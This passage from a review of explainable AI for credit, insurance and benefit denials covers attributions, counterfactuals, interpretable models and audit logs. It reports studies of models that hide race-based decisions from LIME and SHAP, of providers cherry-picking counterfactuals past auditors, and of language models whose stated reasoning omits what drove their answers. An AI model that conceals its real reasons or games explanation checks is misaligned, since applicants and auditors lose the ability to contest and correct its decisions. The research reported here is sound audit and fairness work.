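A now gets two thirds, and B and C get one sixth each. Both calculations are correct, but they explain different things.

The missing invoice (A) is the largest factor either way, so a letter would probably give it as the main reason. If the woman then sends the invoice, her total falls to 22 and the software refuses her again. To avoid refusal, she has to remove A and one other factor.

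A counterfactual explanation deals with this directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed the method with the GDPR in mind, defines the ideal one as the change that alters the inputs as little as possible:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is her claim, x′ is an altered claim, f is the decision and d measures the distance between the two claims. If d counts factors, removing A and B ties with removing A and C. If d counts points, removing A and C is the smaller change, at 40 points instead of 42. But if a builder repaired the roof before anyone photographed it, only removing A and B would help her, and the search will not account for this unless someone marks C as impossible to change.

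### Disagreement and manipulation

The tools tested on refused credit applicants often gave different reasons for the same refusal, and the same problem occurs outside credit. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the top factors that six methods gave for the same predictions, using models trained on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, with 20 inputs each, than about criminal defendants, with seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top words.

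The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, they showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) partly defends these methods on the grounds that many of them compute different quantities, like the two calculations for the woman's claim, and so should not be expected to agree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same baseline. A method is faulty if it ranks the factors differently each time someone runs it with the same settings. This argument defends the mathematics well but helps a deployer less, because the law does not specify which quantity makes something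 a "principal reason". US credit rules accept more than one comparison group.

A deployer could exploit that freedom to hide how its model decides. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, while LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution tools, pointed to harmless factors. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a deployer may not need to rig its model, because the choice of method, settings and comparison data already gives it enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest.

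### Reasons that do not help the applicant

An accurate attribution can also mislead people about what to change. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained credit models on three public datasets and wrote the usual notice, listing up to four top factors, for everyone the models refused. They then worked out which changes each person could make and whether those changes would get them approved.

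In one dataset of 5,842 people, 41% of the applicants refused by a simple logistic model could reverse the decision by changing one factor, 37% had to change two or more, and 22% could not reverse it at all. No listed factor would have reversed the refusal on its own in 77% of the notices based on SHAP and 93% of those based on LIME. Even a perfect list could not have included such a factor for the 59% of refused applicants who had none, so the choice of method accounts for 18 points of SHAP's figure and 34 points of LIME's.

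A list of factors also omits how much each one would have to change, and in which direction. In a test on another dataset with a more complex model, one loan applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, the only change in income that would have led to approval was earning at least $581 a month less.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that a counterintuitive explanation is not enough to overturn a refusal. Suppose someone is refused and learns that a lower income would have helped her. She has good reason to distrust the model, but even if she is right that a lower income should not help, the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about some case close to hers. Most models are wrong about some cases, and the decision about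 her may still be correct.

One proposal lists three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a denial. Two of them are evidence that the deployer recorded a fact wrongly and relevant evidence that the model never received, such as a doctor's letter. An explanation of the model cannot reveal that the letter was left out, because the letter was never an input.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, so the same process could have produced many models with about the same accuracy. Suppose an insurer trains ten of them, and six refuse a claim while four approve it. Only one of those answers can be what the recorded facts justify, so the chance that the process gives the wrong one is at least about

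min(6/10, 4/10) = 40%

The calculation would no longer apply if the insurer had a good reason to prefer the model it used. Without such a reason, the refusal depended partly on luck, and the claimant has a strong case for a fresh decision.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

The EU court did not specify which counterfactual a company must report when several are possible. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and gives an example in which one type yields a single answer and another yields eight.

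Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, used a standard set of census records to test whether an auditor could catch a provider that leaves out revealing explanations. The simulated provider claimed to give the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the full code and checked ten people found nothing wrong. Checking 100 people exposed eight cases in which an explanation with fewer changes existed.

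The auditor's task is harder if the provider does not fix the random settings of its software. Hinns and colleagues compared censored and uncensored explanations 100 times, averaging each comparison over 500 people. In 25 of these comparisons, the censored explanations needed fewer changes, so they looked better than the uncensored ones. The researchers conclude that rules should fix the procedure in advance and require reproducible results, because selective disclosure is so hard to detect reliably afterwards.

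The best counterfactual also depends on how the person wants to use it. Advice on how to succeed next time, which researchers call recourse, should mention only things they can change. A challenge to the past decision may need to cite facts they cannot change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that "you would have been accepted if you were white" is useless as advice but strong evidence for a complaint.

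Ruling out discrimination takes many such tests. A model might still refuse a black woman if someone changes only her race or only her sex in the record, but accept her if they change both. With k suspect characteristics that each have one alternative, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can interpret directly. Recent comparisons suggest that the loss of accuracy, the usual objection to such models, is often small.

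*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a complex model with an additive one, which sums a separate curve for each input. Given one case of each outcome, the complex model ranked the pair correctly 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90.0%. The paper still favours the complex model with post hoc explanations, because it is more accurate and the explanations recover most of what the additive model would have shown. That may be true for understanding a model in general, but it does not show whether the reasons in one person's denial letter are right.

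The performance lost by using an interpretable model varies greatly with the data. *XNNTab* (2025) tested an interpretable neural network on seven datasets, scoring it from 0 to 1. The network came within 0.02 of the best complex model on six datasets but fell 0.064 short on the seventh. Logistic regression, the conventional simple method, scored 0.701 against 0.716 on one dataset and 0.358 against 0.974 on another.

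A larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), compared 16 interpretable methods using 216 datasets. A dataset's characteristics predicted the best method fairly well when the task was to estimate a number, such as a length of stay, but less well when it was to sort cases into categories, such as approve or refuse. For sorting tasks, a deployer would therefore have to test several methods on its own claims.

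A model may also be interpretable only in theory. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that popular additive models with paired inputs can have curves too irregular for a practitioner to check against her knowledge of the subject. Koike restricted each pair to a simple shape and nearly matched their accuracy on six datasets. An agency that buys an "interpretable" model should therefore ask a caseworker to explain a few decisions with it before relying on the label.

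A slightly less accurate model could still lead to fewer wrong insurance and benefit denials if people could spot its mistakes and appeal, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

### Language models and their stated reasons

Researchers test whether a language model's written reasoning reports what drove its answer by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason step by step disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that, even without a planted hint, the reasoning often fails to report what drove the answer.

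Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard ones, in which researchers ask the model for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and altering it must change the answer. An insurer could check the second condition on its own denials by rerunning a nursing home case with the forecast discharge date removed from the file. If the model recommends ending coverage only when it has the date, but the draft letter mentions only the patient's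 mobility, the letter omits a factor that affected the recommendation.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models often keep writing long after they have reached it. The stated reasoning may therefore be least faithful for routine denials, since easy decisions require little reasoning. Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that they generally are, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that they are less faithful.

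An agency can avoid part of this problem by letting fixed rules decide and using the language model only to write the explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this on simplified US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, along with four sets of rules for access to computer systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that the assets were over the limit, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

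The woman's insurance claim has the same structure. It has two independent grounds for refusal, A alone and B with C. Arunkumar V shows that an explanation can lead to an approval only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from every such ground. The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models this way. On cases with several reasons for refusal, the results were:

| Models | Share of explanations that cited enough facts to reverse the refusal |
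|---|---|
| Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |

Even the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. The cases were invented combinations of facts, so the figures do not measure how often real applicants would get bad advice. The test was also lenient, because it counted an explanation as successful if any change to the facts it cited would work. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, their advice worked exactly as written in only 8% to 56% of cases.

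The study also suggests that an agency should ask the model for every applicable rule, which improved 14 of the open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. The results also support computing all the reasons from the rules and including them in the prompt, which brought three small models to 95% on average. A chatbot will often be guessing when it explains decisions made by a system whose rules it doesn't have. One larger model fell from 97% to 58% when it had the decision but not the rules, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

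Arunkumar V also used language models to check the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models accepted nearly every explanation. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best model separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. A human auditor who checks only whether each letter is true could miss the same failures.

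Other studies in insurance and benefits cover different tasks. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models drafted doctors' requests for insurers to approve treatment for 45 invented patients. The letters scored above 97% for content and contained no made-up clinical facts, but left out administrative details that insurers need. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) provides material for predicting the outcome of insurance appeals and warns that a wrong prediction could persuade a patient to give up a case she would have won.

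*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) comes closer to checking denials. It compares the legal rules with the explanations that California agencies gave for food-benefit decisions, as quoted in appeal rulings. This can show that a stated reason is unlawful, but not whether it was the real reason. None of these studies tests a model that an insurer uses to decide claims.

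Researchers also try to read a model's internal activity directly. *XNNTab* does so with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features. However, its network predicts from tables and is far smaller than a language model that reads a hospital file. To prove the reason for a denial, a researcher would have to find the internal feature for, say, "no physiotherapy tried", switch it off and see whether the denial disappears.

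Even that test can mislead, as in the woman's claim, where removing A leaves the refusal in place although A was enough to cause it. The researcher would need to test combinations of features, and a large model has very many. No study described here has done this for a denied claim, so an insurer that offered such evidence in court would be relying on an untested use of the tool.

### Logs, reruns and written criteria

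As in the benefit cases, finding a wrong fact or a badly applied rule does not require an explanation of the model. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has an outdated figure for her debts. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned her debts. If the bank asked her to check her record, she would find the mistake, and the bank could correct it and run the application again.

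This works only if the deployer has kept the record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, although a good record does not by itself give anyone the right to a review. An insurer would have to save what a rerun needs, along with the software's recommendation and a list of the documents the reviewer opened.

Freiesleben and colleagues would go further and let people test a limited number of alternative inputs. The woman with the refused claim could ask what happens if she sends the invoice, and then if she also corrects her address. The answers, "refused" and "approved", would be more useful to her than either set of Shapley values. An outside expert could run the same tests without the source code, which the judge in the UnitedHealth case refused to order the company to disclose.

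*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that a company may log every search and calculation an AI agent performs and still be unable to tell which one determined the result. Rerunning the case with one step altered could help, but the reviewer would have to repeat each test several times because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

The law does not always require the log either. According to the same paper, the delay to the EU's AI Act postponed the duty to build logging into high-risk systems but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, although it had seemed to postpone both. If that is correct, there is a period of about sixteen months when someone refused credit can demand an explanation even though nobody has had to keep the records needed to write it.

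Critics of individual explanations want experts to test the whole system instead, much as regulators test medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this gives the affected person no part in the process. They also describe an error that checking the person's record would not reveal. In their example, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. The model is accurate in general and his record is correct, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can object only if he learns that his diet drove the prediction.

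Written criteria would not help Yaojun, because the model learned the link between diet and fatigue from data. Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose several counterfactuals to test, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. They accept that this would be expensive. Each answer also reveals a little about the model and possibly about the people in its training data, so the deployer would have to limit the number of questions. Some people would use the answers to game the system.

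Both proposals work only if the decision can be rerun with different inputs. They differ mainly in how much the person needs to know before asking for a rerun. A patient with two days to appeal has no time to experiment, so her insurer would still have to give her a reason to start from. Before sending the denial letter, the insurer could rerun her case with the stated problem corrected to check that the result would change.
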